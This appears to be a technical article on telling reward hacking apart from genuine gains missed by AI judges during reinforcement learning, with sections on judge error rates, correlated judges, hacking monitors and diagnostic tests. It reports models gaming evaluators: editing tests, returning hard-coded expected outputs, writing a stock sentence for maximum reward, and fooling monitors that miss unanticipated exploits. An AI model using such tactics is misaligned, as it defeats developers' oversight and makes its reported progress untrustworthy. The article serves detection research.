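Many held-out judges grade on a scale instead of accepting or rejecting. Let $m(q)$ be the average score that the judge gives to work of true quality $q$. If the judge can't distinguish good work from excellent work, $m$ levels off and so does the held-out curve. A gain in quality alone can make the curve fall only if $m$ slopes downwards, so that the judge scores excellent work below good work. A downward slope in $m$ is the graded counterpart of a negative $J$.

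But training rarely changes only quality. Suppose a judge deducts one point for every 100 words, and training makes the answers 5 points better and 800 words longer. The held-out score falls by 3 points. The judge's rule is the same, but its bias has shifted by 8 points because the answers are longer. This counts as a missed gain only if the developers don't mind the extra length. For graded scores, a team should therefore check whether length, format or tone changed along with the score.

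Other judges compare the trained policy's answer with one from the starting model and pick the better. Say the new answer really is better on a share $w$ of prompts and worse on the rest. If the judge picks the better answer with probability $p$ either way, its win rate $W$ for the new policy satisfies

$$W - \tfrac12 = (2p-1)\left(w-\tfrac12\right).$$

A judge that can't tell the answers apart gives a win rate of 50%. If $p$ is above one half, a win rate below 50% means the new policy is worse on most prompts.

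Judges may recognise deteriorations more easily than improvements. Suppose a new policy's answers are better on 60% of prompts and worse on the rest, and the judge recognises 55% of the improvements and 95% of the deteriorations. The new policy then wins 0.55 × 60% + 0.05 × 40% = 35% of comparisons. It loses most comparisons even though it is better on most prompts and the judge beats chance on both improvements and deteriorations. A low win rate is therefore weaker evidence of hacking than it appears. Comparisons also give a judge more opportunity to choose on grounds other than correctness. Kenton and colleagues use this to explain why their policy hacked a judge faster when the judge had to choose between two solutions.

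### From one judge to several

Bayes' rule turns these considerations into a probability. The odds of one hypothesis over another after seeing the evidence equal the earlier odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

A judge's rejection multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by (1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR). This factor is 0.70/0.05 = 14 on the easy problems above, but on hard problems it is 1.12 for judge A and 0.67 for judge B. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before it is judged, a rejection raises the probability that it is wrong to 93% on an easy problem. On a hard problem, a rejection by judge A raises that probability to only 53%, and a rejection by judge B lowers it to 40%.

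For a whole run, the likelihood ratio is partly guesswork, because nobody has a large collection of divergences with known causes. Suppose a team puts the probability of reward hacking at 30%, then sees a held-out judge's score fall. If the team thinks this fall is three times as likely under hacking as under a genuine gain the judge missed, the odds of hacking rise from 3/7 to 9/7, a probability of about 56%.

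Now suppose two more judges show the same fall. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the probability rises to 92%. Independence means that, once we know whether the policy is hacking, one judge's score doesn't help to predict another's. AI judges tend to get the same things wrong, so their errors aren't independent.

Two studies from 2026 measured by how much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a set of reading tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The majority opinion of 100 people supplied the reference label for each item. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, into an effective number of votes:

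$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

With $k$ = 9 judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Many of the items divide people, so the human majority's answer may be doubtful on some of those 51, and the true correlation may be lower.

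Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent judges on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Mixing companies didn't help much, since errors were about as correlated among frontier models from different companies as among three Gemini models.

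As a rough illustration, treat the three judges in the example as 1.4 votes. The combined likelihood ratio is then $3^{1.4}$, or about 4.7, instead of 27. From the same 30% starting point, the probability of hacking is 67% instead of 92%:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of hacking, from 30% | Probability of hacking, from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 3 | 56% | 88% |
| Three judges worth 1.4 votes | 4.7 | 67% | 92% |
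| Three independent judges | 27 | 92% | 98% |

The starting probability matters more here than the second and third judges do. It might be set low for a run rewarded by a reliable answer key, and high for a run rewarded by an AI judge no better than the held-out ones.

Raising a likelihood ratio to the power of 1.4 is only a shortcut. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number of votes describes how much information is lost on average and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. The correlations also come from fixed sets of responses that nobody had optimised against a judge.

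Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a more exact calculation for an answer that passes several verifiers in sequence. Each independent acceptance adds the same amount to the log odds that the answer is right. Correlated acceptances add less each time, because wrong answers that survive the early checks tend to be ones that fool this kind of verifier. In Han's example, half of the answers are right, each check misses 30% of errors, and the correlation between two checks is 0.3. After five acceptances, an answer has a 95.3% chance of being right, but assuming independence gives 99.8%. The first check adds the same amount in both calculations, so the overconfidence comes entirely from giving later checks as much weight as the first.

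The same logic limits how much evidence rejections can provide. Suppose one in five of the policy's correct answers depends on a step that no available judge can follow, so every judge rejects those answers. The probability of a unanimous rejection is then at least 20% when the answer is correct and at most 100% when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 5, however many judges the team consults.

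A judge that makes different mistakes adds more than another judge of the same kind. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, six frontier judges were worth 1.88 votes, and adding five small open models raised that to 3.83. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so each of their votes had a lower likelihood ratio, and the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). Small models are also the most likely to reject work they can't follow, which makes them less useful for spotting missed gains.

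Teams should also avoid treating different judges' verdicts on the same answer as separate observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, doing so made a difference look statistically significant when a test that counted each item once found no significant difference.

### What each mistake costs

Whether 67% is enough to act on depends on the costs. Let $P$ be the probability of hacking, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. Flagging the run as hacking has an expected cost of $(1-P)\,C_F$, and letting it continue has an expected cost of $P\,C_M$. Flagging is cheaper when

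$$P > \frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the team should flag the run at either 67% or 92%. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 75%, and the team should flag the run at 92% but not at 67%, so the decision depends on the correlation between the judges. The correlation changes the decision in this example only when a false alarm is between about 2 and 12 times as bad as a miss.

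How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the team does next. Pausing a run to read some disputed outputs wastes a little time, and the team can resume from a saved checkpoint. If a pause does a twentieth as much harm as missing real hacking, pausing is worthwhile once the probability of hacking passes about 5%. Rolling back a good run throws away a real improvement. Changing the reward to penalise the disputed outputs can be worse, because it trains the policy to stop doing what it had learned.

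Suppose the policy can use two methods for a type of hard problem. A new method gives the right answer 80% of the time, but the held-out judge accepts only 40% of its correct solutions. A familiar method gives the right answer 50% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of its correct solutions. With an answer key as the reward, the new method gets an average reward of 0.80 and the familiar one 0.50, so the policy learns the new method. The team then mistakes the low held-out score for reward hacking and decides to reward an answer only if the key and the judge both approve. The new method now averages 0.32 and the familiar one 0.475, so the policy returns to the familiar method and its accuracy drops from 80% to 50%. The held-out score rises because the judge recognises more of the policy's correct solutions, which would seem to confirm the team's diagnosis.

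The effect is more drastic if the held-out judge replaces the original reward altogether. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common training algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those with above-average reward. In their model, the sign of Youden's index decides the outcome. With $J$ above zero, wrong answers die out, though more slowly when the judge is noisier. At zero, training has no direction, and below zero wrong answers take over. They corrupted the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python programs, and its accuracy on validation problems rose or fell as the sign of $J$ predicted. Training on judge B's verdicts would thus teach the policy to unlearn the 30 hard problems it had solved. (The corruption in these experiments was random, so the policy had no systematic flaw to exploit. A positive $J$ at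 the start doesn't guarantee a good outcome with a real judge, whose $J$ may shrink as the policy learns.)

Undetected reward hacking does more harm the longer training continues. Each further step reinforces the exploit, and the policy may lose skills it gained earlier in the run. Kenton and colleagues point out that without labels, a team can't tell which checkpoint was best. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) cite earlier findings that models which learn simple hacks can go on to more serious ones and can become misaligned in other respects. Hacking that is still undetected at release also harms users, so a team might reasonably require less evidence to delay a release than to change a reward.

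If $P$ is 67% and either mistake means a loss of 100 units, flagging the run still has an expected loss of 33 units. An expert review that settled the question would be worth doing for anything less than 33 units.

### How often hacking detectors are wrong

Some teams replace the ordinary quality judge with a monitor, usually an AI model told to look for reward hacking. Monitors also miss some hacking and flag some work that isn't hacking, and a few studies have counted these mistakes.

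Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy. The agents could see most of the tests, and the researchers kept the rest hidden. Leaving aside nine problems with faulty tests, three agents produced nine programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. On inspection, two were hacks, three were partial solutions that worked for only some inputs, and four were honest attempts that missed an edge case or ran too slowly. Treating a failed hidden test as proof of hacking would have caused a false alarm in at least four of the nine cases. The hidden tests also missed three other partial solutions, which passed every test.

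AI monitors did better. Where the tests were sound, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses across two agents' submissions. On the nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers, it made two false alarms and two misses in 18 submissions, though most of these errors were borderline cases. The agents hacked far more often on those nine problems, so a faulty evaluator can both cause hacking and make it harder to recognise. The comparison is based on just 12 confirmed positives. Gabor and colleagues also read only a sample of the submissions that no detector had flagged, so they may have undercounted the misses.

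Those results might suggest that a good monitor solves the problem, but it is harder to tell hacking from honest failure when both leave the same gap between the visible score and real progress. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a record-keeping task in which an agent could game its completion score. Replaying each attempt showed whether the agent had done so. Of 60 attempts, 14 involved an exploit and 35 were honest failures. One monitoring prompt listed the two forbidden actions, and another defined manipulation by its effect on the score:

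| Monitor | Exploits caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, prompt with list | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, prompt by effect | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt by effect | 9 | 1 |
| Program with two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the prompt mostly traded one kind of mistake for the other in the small monitor, while the more capable one made fewer mistakes in total. Gemini made five misses and one false alarm, and Llama with the list made one miss and twenty false alarms. Llama is still the better choice if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

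In these counts, Gemini was 22.5 times as likely to flag an exploit as an honest failure, while Llama with the list was only 1.6 times as likely. If one in ten suspicious outputs is an exploit, a flag from Gemini raises the probability of an exploit from 10% to 71%, and a flag from Llama raises it to 15%. But Gemini's likelihood ratio is based on a single false alarm. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 1% to 15%, so the true ratio could be as low as 4.

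The monitors were much less reliable on an exploit that their prompts didn't mention. Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly but flagged none of 30 scripted examples. With the right prompt and records, the small Llama monitor flagged the new exploit without flagging honest look-alikes, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened. The two-rule program caught every exploit its author had anticipated but has no rules for others. A monitor's miss rate on known exploits may therefore be a poor predictor of its miss rate on exploits the policy has discovered.

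Detectors that measure only how much a policy has changed can mistake genuine gains for hacking. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes an experiment with a word-guessing game in which a warning went off if records of the old policy's play no longer covered the new policy's choices. The warning went off for every hacked policy tested, but also for the best of the honestly improved ones. None of the six diagnostics tested was specific to hacking. The experiment used one tiny model and a single random seed, but the result makes sense because a policy that has learned something new also behaves differently.

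A monitor's error rates, like any judge's, change when its verdicts are used in training. Wong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in three settings where hacking arose without prompting, and penalised outputs that a monitor flagged. In their coding setting, most runs with a standard monitor still ended in hacking. Four AI monitors had seemed about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones performed better during it. Simulated monitors that erred at random worked at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, probably because the policy can't learn to exploit random errors.

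Stronger penalties suppressed hacking more effectively. But with the heaviest penalty, which rose with the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of runs ended with a model whose answers were almost all wrong.

In three runs, the monitor that supplied the penalty lost 43 points of accuracy, and three monitors that had no part in the training lost 30 to 34 points on the same outputs. The intervals are wide, for one of them from 12 to 48 points. Still, if held-out monitors can lose that much accuracy without influencing the reward, an absence of flags from them late in a run is much weaker evidence against hacking than their error rates before training would suggest.

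## Which tests tell hacking from a gain the judges miss?

Reward hacking and missed gains can produce the same two curves, but they should give different results on other measurements. The table lists eight such measurements.

| Test | Reward hacking predicts | A missed gain predicts | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with known answers | Accuracy stays flat or falls while training reward rises | Accuracy rises | The policy may behave differently on tasks without known answers |
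| A stronger panel checks single criteria | The panel rejects many of the newly credited criteria | The panel confirms credits that the held-out judge denies | Anything the panel can't judge either |
| The policy's own probabilities | The policy stops moving towards the answers it writes when it can see the criteria | It keeps moving towards them | Skills that the criteria don't bring out |
| Held-out judges use the training criteria | The low score remains, unless the policy exploits the criteria themselves | The low score remains | Mainly detects a third cause, a difference in criteria |
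| Rephrasing | Training reward drops when only the wording changes | Training reward holds, and the held-out score may rise | Exploits that survive rewording |
| Breakdown by difficulty | Disputed outputs also occur on problems the held-out judge can solve | Disputed outputs cluster on problems it can't solve | Hacking can cluster on hard problems too |
| Consistency checks | Contradictions stay as common or become more common | Contradictions become rarer | Errors that are consistent with each other |
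| Tasks with no honest solution | The policy "solves" more of them as training goes on | No increase | Exploits that appear only on ordinary tasks |

### Problems with known answers

The most direct test uses problems whose answers the team knows but never shows to the policy or to any judge. Zhou calls this a hidden-anchor audit. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school arithmetic problems and judged them without seeing an answer key. Training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. After two rounds, a program checked the model's final answers to 1,319 new problems against the hidden key. Zhou had turned off the reasoning the model usually does before answering, which kept its accuracy low on an easy task.

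This is the run in which acceptance rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. The audit's main quantity is acceptance minus accuracy. From the acceptance formula in the first section,

$$S-a=\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-a)-(1-\mathrm{TPR})\,a.$$

The first term counts wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers it rejects. The first term can't exceed $1-a$, so a policy that solves most of its problems can't inflate its score by much. At 21% accuracy, the limit was 79 points, and the observed difference reached 73.5. When the policy could reason first, its accuracy was about 84%, the limit was 16 points, and the difference was 8.6.

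The second term matters for missed gains because it can make the difference negative. In the first section's invented run, the held-out judge accepts 45 of 100 answers at step 400. Acceptance exceeds accuracy by 5 points if 40 of those 100 answers are correct, and falls short by 35 points if 80 are. Thirty problems with known answers would usually distinguish these cases, since the policy would solve about 12 in the first and 24 in the second, give or take two or three.

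Zhou also repeated the training five times with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, changing only the random seed. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no clear change in accuracy. In the other two, acceptance didn't rise. A team therefore can't assume that a run is free of reward hacking just because an earlier run with the same set-up was.

The audit may not show how a policy behaves on the tasks a team worries about, and adding more problems won't fix this. Tasks with known answers usually have short answers that a program can check, but the tasks a team worries about often don't. Training rewards whatever works on each kind of task, so a policy might actually solve arithmetic problems but rely on persuasion in essays, even without detecting that it is being tested. A capable model might also recognise a standard test and behave differently on it.

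Old test problems can also mislead because the policy may have seen them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. The gain from random rewards largely vanished on a newer competition. Memorization may explain this. Given the first 60% of each problem in the standard test, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. It is safer to use problems that appeared after the model's initial training, in the same format and from the same source as the training tasks.

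A general benchmark is a poor test for hacking, particularly if an AI judge scores it. Wang and colleagues gave a training judge known biases, such as a bonus for self-praise, so they knew which policies were hacking and roughly when it began. The policy that learned to praise itself fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following test. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, it scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and well above the 8.5 of a policy trained without the bias.

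### Checking the newly credited criteria

If the reward comes from a rubric, a team can look at single criteria instead of whole answers. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and asked what the training judge had started to credit. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that three reference models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) all reject:

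$$E_t=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,U_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts, and $w$ is a criterion's weight in the rubric. $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and otherwise 0. $U_t$ is 1 if all three reference models reject the criterion, and otherwise 0. If the training judge newly credits 20 criteria of equal weight and all three reference models reject 8 of them, the rate is 40%. The rate excludes older credits so that it reflects what training is currently teaching.

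They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy in two subjects, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and the open model GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one:

| Subject | Training judge | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 83% | 39% → 65% |
| Science | Weak | 76% | 63% → 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
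| Science | Strong | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, showed a similar split. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316. The weak-judge policy was hacking by most definitions, but it would not count as hacking under the stricter definition that requires a policy to end up worse than its base model, because it finished well above its starting score.

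When policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained against the weak medical judge, their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. They got higher scores from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but their exploitation rates rose no faster. This is weak evidence against the view that a wider capability gap makes hacking worse.

The training judges' errors, 53,447 in all, fell into three groups:

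- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them, such as two examples when the criterion asked for three.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer never stated, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, for instance by accepting a related concept or any mention of the right topic.

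The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but these proportions hardly varied between judges or subjects, or during training. So a team that reads a judge's mistakes on an early checkpoint may know what the policy will exploit later.

All of this assumes that the panel is right. The researchers sorted the errors by having GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge had been fooled, so it would probably name a mistake by the training judge even where the panel had wrongly rejected good work. They also compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5.

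The stronger judge's exploitation rate of 15% to 28% is hard to interpret, because some of the credits that the panel denied may be correct. The weak judge's results are more convincing evidence of hacking, because its exploitation rate rose during training and HealthBench scores fell at around the same time.

To look for missed gains, a team needs an evaluator stronger than the held-out judge. The team would count the criteria that the training judge newly credits, the held-out judge rejects and the stronger evaluator accepts. Without one, splitting an answer into criteria can still help, because a judge that can't assess a whole treatment plan may be able to check whether it gives a dose.

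### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no judge. They had the policy write ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in view, and then calculated how probable the same policy would find those answers without the rubric. If training has taught the policy what the rubric asks for, the two probabilities should move closer together. They call the difference the self-internalization gap:

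$$\Delta=\text{average of}\ \big[\ell_{\text{prompt only}}-\ell_{\text{prompt and rubric}}\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log probability per token of an answer. The gap is normally negative, and a gap of zero would mean that seeing the rubric makes no difference. Suppose the policy gives tokens a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is then ln(0.40/0.50) = −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.11.

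The gap correlated strongly with the panel's score in all four runs (0.91 to 0.97). But any two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training reward peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, so with a weak judge it gave no sign that the policy had stopped improving.

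The signal would be worthless if the answers written with the rubric got worse during training, because the gap could then close without the policy's ordinary answers improving. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel scored the rubric answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, while the ordinary answers never reached 0.38. Longer answers don't explain the result either, because length grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

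The study didn't test whether the signal would still work if the policy became better than the panel, since its policies had at most 32 billion parameters and the panel consisted of frontier models. It might, because the calculation doesn't use a judge, so a weak judge can't distort it. But the evidence that the gap reflects quality comes mostly from the panel. The gap also measures only how closely the policy imitates its own rubric-guided answers. If the policy found a better method and used it only when the rubric was absent, the gap would widen, and the team might raise a false alarm. If it used the method in both situations, the gap might not change. A gap that stops closing is therefore weak evidence of hacking when the policy may have outgrown its rubric.

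The gap can also close while answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### When the judges apply different criteria

That preference is the reversal described in the first section, where Mahmoud and colleagues' three reference models mostly preferred the trained policy when given the training rubric and the original model without it. The judges detected the improvement by the rubric's standards when given the rubric, so this isn't a gain they missed. They also needn't have misapplied either set of instructions, because they were given two different questions.

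Without the rubric, they rated both models' answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The policy met 42.5% of the criteria that reward including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content, down from 51.6%.

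The judges who worked "without the rubric" still had criteria. Their instructions listed the qualities in the table, as well as safety, and told them to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. With different instructions, the preference for the original model might have been smaller.

Held-out judges may give a low score because their criteria differ from those used in training. A team can test for this by giving them the training criteria. If the low score disappears, the team has to decide which criteria it wants, and more accurate judges won't help with that decision. If the low score remains, the cause is more likely an error by one of the judges. The test can mislead when the policy exploits the training rubric itself, because the low score disappears then too.

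### Rephrasing and style

Rewriting a policy's answers in other words should lower the reward if the policy has learned a style that its training judge scores highly, but not if it has learned better content. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% of a policy's reward gain vanished after rephrasing. Gupta and Joshi repeat the figure in their survey, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

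They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition mathematics using a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. On problems from the following year's competition, training raised the policy's average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewriting the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472, a drop equal to 43% of the gain from training.

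The policy's accuracy on its training problems never rose above about 4%, so the other 57% of the gain, which survived rephrasing, was mostly hacking too. It presumably survived because the solutions contained elaborate but wrong mathematics that earned a high reward in any wording. Although a drop in reward after rephrasing is evidence of hacking, the lack of a drop is only weak evidence of a genuine gain.

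Tiwari and colleagues also trained against a second reward model, which penalises wrong steps. The policy soon wrote only a sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. It received the maximum reward with zero accuracy, and a paraphrase of that sentence would probably have earned the same reward. In Zhou's arithmetic runs, the wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were cleanly structured and shorter than before, so rewording them is unlikely to expose them.

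The 43% also lacks a control, because the researchers don't report how rephrasing affected the reward for the untrained policy's solutions. Rephrasing might lower the reward of any text. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, it changed the reward by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that most of the 0.169 drop was not a general effect of rephrasing. But that test used a larger reward model from the same family.

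Reward models also differ in which harmless edits affect them most. *EST-PRM* (2026) applied meaning-preserving edits to 4,687 solutions and found two reward models most sensitive to the position of steps and two others most sensitive to added steps. Trying several kinds of edit is therefore worthwhile.

The held-out judge should score the rewritten outputs as well. If putting a disputed solution into conventional notation raises its held-out score, the judge was probably rejecting the notation rather than the mathematics. A capable model may fix errors while it rephrases, so someone has to check whether it did.

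Another approach is to estimate how much a judge likes a style and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that comparisons between different answers can't provide that estimate. In the usual statistical model, a judge's preference for answer A over answer B depends on

$$(\theta_A-\theta_B)+c\,(x_A-x_B),$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is a feature of its style such as length, and $c$ is how much the judge likes that feature. Now add $\delta x$ to the quality of every answer and subtract $\delta$ from $c$. The two changes cancel, so every prediction stays the same. If long answers keep winning, the judge may be neutral and the long answers better, or the answers may be equally good and the judge biased. More comparisons of the same kind can't settle which.

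Software meant to remove a length bias gets around this by assuming that length and quality are unrelated. In an experiment where the researchers made that true, the correction worked well. With it, Llama-3.1-8B as the judge found 82% of the five best answers in a pool of 30, up from 50%. But the benefit shrank as quality and style became more closely related, and the correction began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. It also made results worse on two existing datasets.

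A length correction could make a real gain look like hacking, because real improvement often changes style. A policy that learns to write out full derivations will produce longer solutions, and the correction would subtract part of that improvement.

Xu and colleagues propose keeping the correction only if it improves agreement with a few trusted labels. With ten or more labelled items, this check never wrongly approved the correction in 6,000 decisions, although the true error rate could be as high as 6%. They also propose showing the judge a short and a long version of the same content. Because the quality is equal, any preference must come from the style. An evaluator can apply this test to a disputed output by rephrasing it at two lengths.

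### Where the disputed outputs fall

In the figures from the second section, judges reject 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Missed gains should therefore cluster on problems that the held-out judge can't solve. To measure difficulty for the judge, a team can have it attempt each problem several times without seeing the policy's answer.

Suppose the training reward accepts 100 answers to easy problems and the held-out judge rejects 10 of them. At the rates above, the judge would reject fewer than one correct answer, so at least nine of the ten are probably wrong. We can infer very little from ten rejections among 100 answers to hard problems, because if half of those answers were correct, the judge would reject about 25 of the correct ones.

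Disputed outputs that fall mainly on hard problems don't show a missed gain, however, because hacking can produce the same pattern. A policy answers hard problems wrong more often, so it can gain more there by getting wrong answers accepted. Zhou's limit of $1-a$ implies the same thing, since scores can be inflated most where accuracy is lowest. The breakdown is therefore most useful when many disputed outputs fall on problems the judge can solve, which points to hacking.

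A judge can also be more reliable if it solves the problem first. In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2%. A version of the judge that solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer still accepted 97% of correct answers.

The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problems, and it could solve about 93% of these. On programming tasks, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters did worse when it had to commit to its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. When a judge can't solve a problem, accepting only answers that match its own means rejecting every correct one. A team should therefore use this method to look for hacking on problems the judge can solve, and expect it to miss gains on the rest.

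### Contradictions that a weaker judge can see

On some tasks, people can't check any single answer but can see when two answers conflict. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this into a general test, using inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though we can't tell which.

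One test used Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect who is winning, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), the evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions. Giving the program eight times as much search cut failures on this and similar chess tests by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

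Both results apply to a policy that may have surpassed its judges. Stronger play came with fewer contradictions, so a falling contradiction rate across checkpoints is some evidence of a genuine gain. But even a superhuman program contradicts itself occasionally, so a few contradictions in a policy's work don't show that it is hacking. The useful measure is how the rate compares with that of earlier checkpoints on the same sets of related questions.

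Passing such consistency tests proves little, because a policy that applies the same wrong formula everywhere also passes. So does one that gives the same output to every problem, as some of the policies trained without an answer key eventually did. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) recommends measuring how often answers are both consistent and wrong before relying on consistency. This measurement requires some known answers. Adding consistency to the reward would also make it unreliable as a test, because the policy could learn to be consistent without becoming more accurate.

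The same logic applies to the judges. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two experts who disagree can't both be completely right, while two who agree might have any level of accuracy. In the first section's table, the training judge and the held-out judge disagree on 51 of 100 answers. Exactly one of them is wrong each time, so together they make at least 51 errors, and at least one judge is wrong on 26 or more. At least one judge must therefore be less than 80% accurate on these answers, but the disagreements don't show which one.

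### Tasks with no honest solution

A team can also give the policy tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so that a gain in skill cannot explain a success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made programming tasks impossible by changing their tests to contradict the written description. For example, a description may ask for a function that counts certain numbers, while a test demands 3 where the correct count is 2. Models were told to stop and report such conflicts, so any model that passed had disobeyed the instructions.

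GPT-5 passed 76% of impossible tasks based on real software projects, but 2.9% of those based on short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected output, or redefined when two values count as equal. Newer models also hack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the instructions discouraged hacking.

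How often a model passes impossible tasks depends heavily on its instructions. On one set of puzzles, GPT-5 passed 92% of the impossible tasks under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under a strict one. Zhong and colleagues also let models flag a faulty task and stop, which lowered GPT-5's rate on one set of software tasks from 54% to 9%. A single rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular gain is genuine. Testing successive checkpoints on the same impossible tasks, with the same instructions as in training, is more informative. If the rate rises along with the training reward, the policy is probably learning to exploit its evaluator.

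*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) is a gentler version in which most tasks have an honest solution as well as a shortcut. AI agents had to build models that predict values in a table. The public test set had a flaw that raised scores, and a hidden test set lacked it. AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as hacking. On the task scored by accuracy, the typical gap between public and hidden scores was 25 points in runs classified as hacking and half a point in the others. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. Most of the honest runs also did slightly worse on the hidden set, so a small gap isn't a sign of hacking.

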